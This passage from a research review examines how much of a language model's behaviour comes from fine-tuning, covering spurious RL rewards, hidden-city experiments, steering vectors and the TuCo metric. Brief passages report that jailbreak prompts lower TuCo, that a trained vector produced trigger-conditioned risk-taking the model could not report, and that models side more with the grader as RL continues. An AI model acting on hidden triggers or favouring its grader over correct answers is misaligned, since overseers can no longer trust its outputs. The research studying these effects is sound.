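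Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues trace the difference to behaviour learned in pretraining. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, which it could not run, and those solutions were correct more often than the others. Random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The random rewards therefore amplified a prior for a method of solving problems, which is comparable to a prior for "Paris" but harder to notice.

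It is less clear how random rewards can amplify a behaviour, because on average they favour no answer over another. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can multiply a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This leaves more room to increase behaviour that is already common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Their analysis suggests that clipping makes a model's answers less varied but provides no useful learning signal.

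### Disputes over the baseline

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu soon examined the starting scores reported in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the untrained model, when properly tested, scored higher than the trained one.

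Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, identified one cause. The tests wrapped each question in a chat template (markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), a format Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained on. Without the template, the model scored much higher before training, and most of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. Shao and colleagues themselves report in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did.

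These objections weaken the claim that random rewards improve mathematical ability, but they strengthen the case for placebo training. The run with correct rewards started from the same low score and could benefit from the same change of format, so its 29.1-point gain is also in doubt. The placebo run revealed this problem before anyone had identified the cause.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It could not do this for any problem in a newer set. When the researchers trained and tested it on freshly generated arithmetic, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation, after finding that a newer model, Qwen3-8B,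 gained from incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo models stayed at a low level.

Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama models too. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found them on newly generated problems, whose answers no model could have memorised. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same sample answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Since the training was identical, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

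Mao and colleagues then replaced the maths problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. When the placebo training worked, it brought out an ability the model already had, and a two-sentence instruction in a question-and-answer template was enough to direct it.

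The effect does not always appear. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, which used a different training algorithm, reversing the rewards for half of the questions led to no learning. Shao and colleagues are also more cautious in their revised abstract of February 2026, where they write that large gains from random rewards can occur on Qwen models but "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. The size of a placebo effect depends on the base model, the prompt and the algorithm, so experimenters cannot rely on an estimate from another study.

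### Counting cities as well as runs

A comparison also needs a realistic margin of error, which depends on what the experimenter counts as one piece of evidence. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times on the same five cities, which gives 50 results. These results are not independent evidence of how well models identify hidden cities, because if Paris is easy to identify, it will be easy in all ten runs. Repeating the runs shows how much the score varies with chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, but not how much it would change with different cities.

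Suppose the average score varies between cities with a standard deviation of 30 points, and repeated runs on the same city vary with a standard deviation of 15 (both figures are invented). The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true average for cities of this kind, is then:

**standard error² = 30² / number of cities + 15² / number of results**

| Design | Models trained | Different cities | Results | Standard error |
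|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs on the same five cities | 10 | 5 | 50 | 13.6 points |
| A hundred runs on the same five cities | 100 | 5 | 500 | 13.4 points |
| Ten runs, each on five new cities | 10 | 50 | 50 | 4.7 points |

Training ten times as many models on the same cities barely reduces the standard error, because more runs shrink only the second term, which was already tiny. Changing the cities with each run cuts the standard error by about two thirds and requires no extra training. The formula leaves out anything that affects a whole run, such as a bad learning rate, but only large effects of this kind would require more runs on the same cities.

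Computing the standard error from the ten run averages alone would give about 2.1 points instead of 13.6. The 2.1 figure correctly describes how much the average would vary if someone repeated the experiment on the same five cities, but it is far too small as a margin of error for hidden cities in general.

Resampling gives a margin of error without assuming any standard deviations, provided that the experimenter resamples the right thing:

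1. Draw as many cities as the experiment used, at random and with replacement, so that some cities appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each city drawn, take all of its runs, or a random sample of them.
3. Compute the average score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Even this is unreliable with five cities, which give only 126 different combinations to draw. The usual formula for small samples multiplies the standard error by 2.8. In the example, an average of 56% would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 94%.

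When an experiment compares models, the unit of analysis is the comparison. For placebo training, the experimenter subtracts each city's placebo score from its score with real clues, then resamples these differences. The subtraction also removes much of the variation between cities, because a city that is easy to guess has higher scores in both conditions. For counterbalancing, the unit is a pair of cities. Istanbul and Ankara count as one pair no matter how many times the experimenter trains on them. A general claim about neighbouring cities would need many more pairs, such as Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo.

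Published comparisons often fall short of this standard. Terry trained one model on each region's teams, so the nine political questions describe two models in detail but provide only one comparison between regions. Højmark and colleagues report rates from a single fine-tuned model per setting, and their error bars reflect only the variation from sampling its answers. They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. But any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. As the researchers point out, the finding that models side more with the grader as reinforcement learning continues comes from one run of one family of models.

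Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics that also seemed to improve on other subjects. Across four pairs of base and trained models, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions came from the trained models putting their answers where the scoring program looked for them. The 95% interval, 77% to 87%, comes from resampling questions. Lyu says clearly that it does not cover variation between pairs of models or between benchmarks, and shows that variation separately by leaving out one pair or benchmark at a time. The caution was justified, because in a larger pair trained by another method, almost none of the gain was due to answer format.

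More runs are worthwhile when training is erratic. In one of Mao and colleagues' comparisons, sixteen runs from the same checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points, but the best rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate US presidents in response to numerical codes, then tested them on presidents they had left out. Some runs reached perfect accuracy while others stayed at chance, though they differed only in random seed. A single run in either experiment could have been badly misleading. A small pilot with a few cities and a few runs of each will show whether results vary more between cities or between runs, and so which to spend the rest of the budget on.

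## Deciding how much of a behaviour came from fine-tuning

Asking whether fine-tuning caused a behaviour involves three questions: whether the behaviour would have occurred without fine-tuning, whether its content came from the fine-tuning data, and whether fine-tuning created new mechanisms in the model or redirected existing ones. The answers can differ, and each question needs its own kind of test.

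Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did much better than chance when asked about the food in City 50337, where the correct answer was French. But some of its correct answers might have occurred without fine-tuning, because a base model that defaults to Paris for an unnamed city would also pick boeuf bourguignon.

The training data contain only distances and directions and never mention food. The model learned from them to link the code name to Paris, or at least to France. The link from Paris to its food comes from pretraining. If an experimenter replaced Paris's distances with those of Lagos, the model should switch to Nigerian food. The answer therefore depends on the training data, even though the answer does not appear there.

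The model could already answer questions about food in Paris, so training may only have made the code name work like the word "Paris", without adding new mechanisms for answering. Test scores can't show whether this is so, and the evidence has to come from looking inside the model or from limiting what training can change.

| Behaviour after fine-tuning | Would it have occurred without the training? | Did its content come from the training data? | Did it need new machinery? |
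|---|---|---|---|
| Naming French food for City 50337 | Sometimes, by guessing | Only the city's identity did | Probably not |
| Writing Python in maths solutions after random rewards | Yes, but less often | No | No |
| Giving the medical identifier for ataxia | Rarely | Yes | A new stored fact, but probably no new way of recalling facts |

"Without the training" can mean either no fine-tuning at all or fine-tuning on data without the clues. In the earlier invented example with scrambled distances, fine-tuning as a whole added 26 points to the probability of "Paris", but the clues added only 11. Both figures are correct, so a paper should state which one it reports.

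### One added vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, by Atticus Wang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on the mechanism in the hidden-city task. It examines what fine-tuning changed inside Gemma 3 12B. At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The extra weights that LoRA trains at a layer add a second vector to this one, which could in principle be different for every token.

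The researchers recorded the added vectors for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared the directions of all 780 pairs. Almost all the vectors lay along nearly the same line, so training had mostly taught the model to add one fixed direction, whatever the text was about.

The researchers next tried to reproduce the behaviour without the trained weights, by adding only that direction to the base model's activity. They used a related task, in which a model has to identify an unnamed function such as 3x + 2 from examples of its inputs and outputs. At early layers the direction worked about as well as the trained weights, but less reliably. Training a vector from scratch, without LoRA, also worked on this task and, at a few layers, in the Tokyo case.

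Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which other parts of the model use to answer questions about the city. Training finds a vector that steers the code name towards this representation, and the model can then answer questions about food or language without further learning. This is plausible because the vector was trained only on distances and directions, which contain no information about Japanese food.

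However, the learned vectors had little in common with the obvious candidate for a Tokyo vector, which is the model's activity for the real name minus its activity for the code name. Repeating the training with a different random seed also produced noticeably different vectors. The tokens most closely associated with the Tokyo direction were "teger", "URI" and "engender", while the list for a model trained to prefer safe options included "cautious" and "lowering". For Tokyo, the claim that training points to an existing concept therefore rests on the model's behaviour rather than on anything recognisable in the vector.

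A direction that the model adds to every text also makes it harder to tell what the model learned. If the direction pushes the model towards Tokyo, the model may answer "Tokyo" for any code name. It would then have learned a new default answer rather than a fact about one city. An experimenter can check by asking about code names that were not in the training data.

The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one model and depends on the layer, and LoRA throughout the model failed on the city task. Wang and colleagues hid one city at a time, whereas GPT-3.5 learned five together and had to treat each code name differently. One fixed vector might still be enough for this. In another task, a fixed vector made the model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, apparently by changing which earlier tokens the model drew on. But the model could not report that it had a trigger,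 so it did not succeed at out-of-context reasoning.

Other studies have found similar results. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), which studies models that can describe behaviour they learned in fine-tuning, reports that a single vector reproduced the target behaviour in every setting. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning while leaving the base model's weights unchanged. The vectors produced much of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning gives. The vector at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" and "Step". This resembles the finding that an opening sentence about Python could raise a model's maths score without any training.

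*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* restricts training even further, to only the vectors that represent newly invented symbols. The training data consisted of statements such as a < b and b < c. The models could then judge statements such as a < c better than chance, though not consistently. Since the rest of the model did not change, the ability to chain comparisons must have existed before this training.

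All of these experiments show that mechanisms the model had before fine-tuning are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning uses only those mechanisms when it can change every weight.

### Learning built on old knowledge

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, let training change every weight and taught models associations that no base model could know. They started with facts from pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned a random animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences about a fictional novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the model would also give a crab to Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

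Because the animals are assigned at random, a model that favours crabs does no better than guessing. A model that labels held-out places correctly must have learned from the fine-tuning data which animal goes with places like Paris. But those data contain nothing about what Paris and Munich have in common, so the model's knowledge of that must predate fine-tuning.

The researchers repeated this for 70 kinds of fact (relations), including the cities where companies are headquartered and the latitudes and populations of towns. Each relation had at least five possible answers, with at least four training examples per answer. They used 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model saw every training fact 80 times, in four wordings, and was tested with a fifth wording. All the models learned their training facts perfectly, but their accuracy on the held-out items depended on the relation.

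The best predictor was how linearly readable the original facts were before fine-tuning. To measure this, Mehri and Schütze recorded the base model's activity as it processed each name, compressed it to 16 numbers, and fitted a probe to pick the right answer, such as the continent. They scored the probe only on names they had not used to fit it, and subtracted the score for always choosing the most common answer. They also measured recall, which is how often the base model answered correctly when asked for the original fact.

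| Predictor of success on held-out items | Correlation across the 70 relations (range over 11 models) |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and the fame of the names in a large pretraining corpus. Controlling for fame alone left the correlation at 0.85 to 0.91, so models' greater ease in learning about famous things does not fully explain the result. In the smallest model, reassigning the animals or replacing them with 13 other kinds of word, such as artefacts or locations, made almost no difference.

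A model can therefore recall a fact without being able to build on it. Mehri and Schütze call a fact "active" in a task if it supports this kind of learning and "inert" if it doesn't.

The models' mistakes are consistent with this. A model that labels Munich "zebra" has in effect placed it in Asia. The researchers translated 37,571 wrong labels back into answers in this way and compared them with the probe's three highest-ranked answers for each name. The wrong answer was among those three in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. It was among the base model's own top three in only 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most mistakes still have some other explanation.

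A linear probe would score the same if Europe were renamed "crab" and the other continents were also given animal names. Linear readability therefore measures how well a simple classifier could do the new task using the base model's existing representations. Fine-tuning could have changed those representations, but its success still correlated strongly with the classifier's. This is good evidence that training mostly attached new labels to groupings the model already had, but it is not proof, because nobody changed how readable a relation was to see whether learning changed with it.

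Models can evidently use prior knowledge to learn from fine-tuning, although it can also be a rival explanation for what looks like learning. The base model has no reason to favour a crab for Munich, so the log-odds rule correctly attributes the improvement to training, even though the model had to know something about Munich to improve. Subtracting the prior for an answer removes lucky guesses but keeps this kind of learning. Removing all relevant knowledge from an experiment would remove the learning too, which may be part of why models that could combine an invented fact with a real one failed with two invented facts.

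In the hidden-city task, Paris is easy to guess because it is famous, but the model probably also knows its location more accurately than that of a lesser-known city. When a model fails to identify a small town, it may be favouring a more famous city, or it may not know well enough where the town is. An experimenter could distinguish these causes before fine-tuning by training a probe to predict cities' coordinates from the base model's activations. The best cities to hide would be those that the probe places accurately but the base model rarely names.

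### True and false inferences

A model that builds on what it already knew can still answer incorrectly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same process produces both sound and unfounded inferences. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about 100 invented people, 20 in each of five cities. The training data included everyone's city, but the language of only four people per city. They then tested the models on which language the other 16 spoke.

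One version used the real languages, so people in Paris spoke French. Another mixed them up, so people in Paris spoke Mandarin. Further versions paired things that have no real connection, such as country of birth and programming language. If the training data include four people who were born in Brazil and program in Assembly, a model may predict that Daniel Gray also programs in Assembly, when the only fact it was given about him is that he was born in Brazil.

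The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates (for example, the five cities and the five languages), where 0 means the model ranked it first.

| Model | Real languages | Mixed-up languages | Birth country and programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 |
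| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

A model choosing at random among ten candidates would average 4.5, and one that knew only that the answer was a language would average 2.0. Against these baselines, Gemma learned the arbitrary pairings very well and Llama partly learned them, while Qwen2 and Mistral learned little or nothing of the mixed-up languages. Huang and colleagues conclude that models pick up real and fictitious associations from very few examples. Their results support this more strongly for some models and pairings than for others. The results are also best cases, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test result.

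In the version with real languages, a model that already associates Paris with French needs to learn only that a person lives in Paris, and the four examples of French speakers may add nothing. A near-perfect score on this version is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn to link a city to a language from four examples. The version with mixed-up languages is a much better test, because the link from Paris to Mandarin can only have come from the fine-tuning data.

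Huang and colleagues also analysed a one-layer model mathematically to explain why arbitrary links spread. Suppose that the data give both facts for *a* of the people in each group and only one fact for the other *b*. Under their assumptions, the margin by which the expected answer beats any other for those *b* people is at least:

**margin ≥ √(a / b), up to a maximum of 1**

Here 1 is the minimum margin for facts that were in the training data. With 4 and 16 people, the bound is 0.5, and it stays above zero as long as *a* is at least one. This is because training favours the simplest weights that fit the data, in a precise mathematical sense, and these treat people in the same group alike. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the link is true. The model in this analysis had no pretraining, so the theory doesn't explain why the real languages were easier.

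An experimenter who tests only for true consequences of the training data will miss false conclusions the model has drawn from it. For example, a model that has mistaken Ankara for Istanbul may say that the Bosphorus runs through the hidden city, which follows logically from the mistake. The test should therefore include questions whose answers differ between the correct city and the most likely wrong one, and the experimenter should record which wrong answers the model gives.

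### What a percentage can hide

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) propose a single number, Tuning Contribution (TuCo), to measure how much of a response came from fine-tuning. The measure relies on how each layer of a language model adds its output to a running state and passes that state to the next layer.

To calculate TuCo, the experimenter runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt and also gives the running state at each layer to the base model's version of that layer. What the base layer would add is the base component. What the fine-tuned layer actually adds, minus the base component, is the fine-tuning component. The experimenter adds up each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer, and then compares their sizes:

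**TuCo = size of total fine-tuning component / (size of total base component + size of total fine-tuning component)**

TuCo is |F| / (|B| + |F|), where B and F are the two totals and the size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A TuCo of 0.3 means that the fine-tuning component makes up 30% of the combined size.

The researchers tested this on nine open chat models with up to 13 billion parameters, using the pretrained version of each as the base model. TuCo was usually higher for chat prompts than for ordinary web text, as expected of models trained to chat. For eight of the models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text at least 89% of the time; the figure for the ninth was 63%. Prompts designed to get round a model's safety training mostly lowered TuCo. The researchers compared successful and failed attacks on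 six models, and in four of them TuCo was clearly lower when the attack succeeded.

The researchers also changed the size of the fine-tuning component while the models were running. Increasing it by 25% raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. This is causal evidence because the behaviour changed when they intervened. Calculating TuCo for a particular response involves no such intervention, and the size of the value doesn't show whether training changed the answer.

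The table illustrates this with two-layer models, using single numbers in place of vectors. The base model's second layer adds a copy of its input. Model A is an example from Nuti and colleagues, and Model B is a variation on it.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model A | Fine-tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer adds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second layer adds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Final state | 2 | 2 | 3 |
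| Total base component | – | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total fine-tuning component | – | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| TuCo | – | 25% | 0% |

Model A ends in the same state as the base model and gives the same answer, yet its TuCo is 25%. Nuti and colleagues regard this as an advantage because TuCo detects internal changes that comparing final states would miss. But Model B has a TuCo of zero despite ending in a different state, because its two changes add up to zero while their effects on the final state don't cancel.

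The French food example has the same problem. Suppose fine-tuning changes an early layer so that City 50337 leads to the representation of Paris, and later layers then retrieve French food exactly as they would have before. TuCo counts what those later layers compute as part of the base component, so TuCo could be small even if the model would never have given this answer without fine-tuning.

The model needs both its old and new parts to produce this answer, so asking how much each contributed is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A better approach is to undo the fine-tuning changes in one layer at a time and check whether the model still gives the answer. Like TuCo, this requires the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models.

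### Bringing out or adding

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has or adds something new. Zhou and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the first view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

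The main argument that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities is how little data it can need. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on just 1,000 examples was enough for a model to match the reasoning performance of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. A model is unlikely to learn to reason from so few examples, so it probably had most of the ability already. The paper also argues that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance, but this doesn't follow from the experiment. The experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can bring out an existing ability, which doesn't rule out that a lot of fine-tuning could create a new one.

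Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. In the new data the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

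Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added a small adjustment on top, which they call a wrapper. They could often restore the original behaviour by removing a few weights or neurons, or by training the model for a few more steps on the original task. A model can therefore appear to have lost an ability that it still has. The finding applies when pretraining has given the model something relevant to reuse, so it is less informative about tasks where it has not.

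In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on biographies of invented people, with six facts about each person, such as birthplace and employer. They compared these models with an ideal one that has only a prior. It knows how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about any individual. Because the researchers had created the data, they could calculate exactly how well this ideal model would do. A model that does better must know something about particular people.

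They then fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. In the first few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. With longer training, the models learned the new facts. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover what they had lost but did not prevent the initial drop.

Fine-tuning can clearly add knowledge, then, though in this case it did so slowly and the model lost some older knowledge. The medical identifiers are further evidence, since the model eventually learned most of those it had never produced in 50 attempts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that forcing in new knowledge makes models less consistent and more likely to invent facts. These findings show that adding knowledge has harmful side effects, not that it is impossible,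 though the paper presents them as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that the models' attention patterns, which determine what they use from earlier in the text, hardly changed during fine-tuning. They reproduced the main effects in a simple network with no attention, and concluded that the important changes were in the feed-forward layers, where models store associations. The models stored new facts but retrieved them in much the same way as before.

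Much of the disagreement therefore comes from answering different questions. The work on wrappers and added vectors suggests that fine-tuning usually reuses mechanisms the model already has, while the work on new people and identifiers shows that it can supply facts the model never had. Neither settles whether a behaviour would have occurred without the training. Even an ability the model already had may never have appeared without fine-tuning, so answering that question still requires a measurement of the base model and a suitable comparison model.

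*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is not a detachable filter over a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and because the pretrained model already reflects the biases of its data. Both points are correct, but fine-tuning can change those weights and still reuse almost everything they do, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiments, where the wrappers were also changes to the weights.

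*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that the terms of the debate are also vague. Some critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after very little fine-tuning, and they reject it as incomplete because performance on many tasks keeps improving for much longer. The paper proposes a clearer definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. For fine-tuning, this suggests asking how much information must be added to the base model to get the new behaviour.

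For simple facts, the prior gives a rough estimate of how much information fine-tuning had to supply. Singling out an answer with a prior of *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. In the earlier invented example, that is 1.7 bits for Paris, with a prior of 0.30, and 10 bits for the small town, with a prior of 0.001. An arbitrary identifier from a catalogue of 19,000 takes about 14 bits, so the 800 that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught their model come to about 11,000 bits, nearly all of which had to come from the fine-tuning data. No one can yet do this calculation for an ability such as reasoning, where the disagreement is greatest.
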